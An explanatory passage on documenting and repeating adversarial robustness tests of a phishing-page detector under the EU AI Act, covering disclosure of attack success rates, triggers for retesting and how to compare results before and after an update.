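Article 15(3) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but it doesn't mention accuracy under attack. Someone choosing a system would need both figures. The draft standard has a clause on documenting tests and another on the instructions for use. A provider can reasonably leave the code for the shared change out of a public version of the report, but should still give the change's success rate.

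### When to test again

The results apply to the tested version of the whole system, not just the model. In the study by Ji and colleagues, updating the list of logos alone changed a detector's catch rate. The company should therefore repeat the relevant tests after any change to the model, thresholds, logo list, screenshot software or analysts' instructions. It should also repeat them when researchers publish a new attack on similar detectors or a real phishing page gets through by a method the test didn't include. Testing on a regular schedule, such as every six months, would catch gradual changes in phishers' methods.

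After a small update, the company can first resubmit the pages that succeeded last time. This is quick, but it shows only whether the old pages still get through. After a larger update, the testers need to develop new attacks.

Results also vary by chance. Nolte and colleagues mention the variance of a robustness score over time as a possible measure of the "consistent" performance that the Act requires, but note that some variation is unavoidable. Suppose the attack by hand succeeds on 30 of 300 pages before an update and 42 of 300 after it. If the two tests used different sets of pages, chance could easily explain the difference.

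If the testers use the same 300 pages both times, they can also see which results changed. Suppose the attack now succeeds on 20 pages where it used to fail, and fails on 8 where it used to succeed. If the update made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so the detector has probably become weaker. This comparison works only if the developers haven't used those pages to train the new version.
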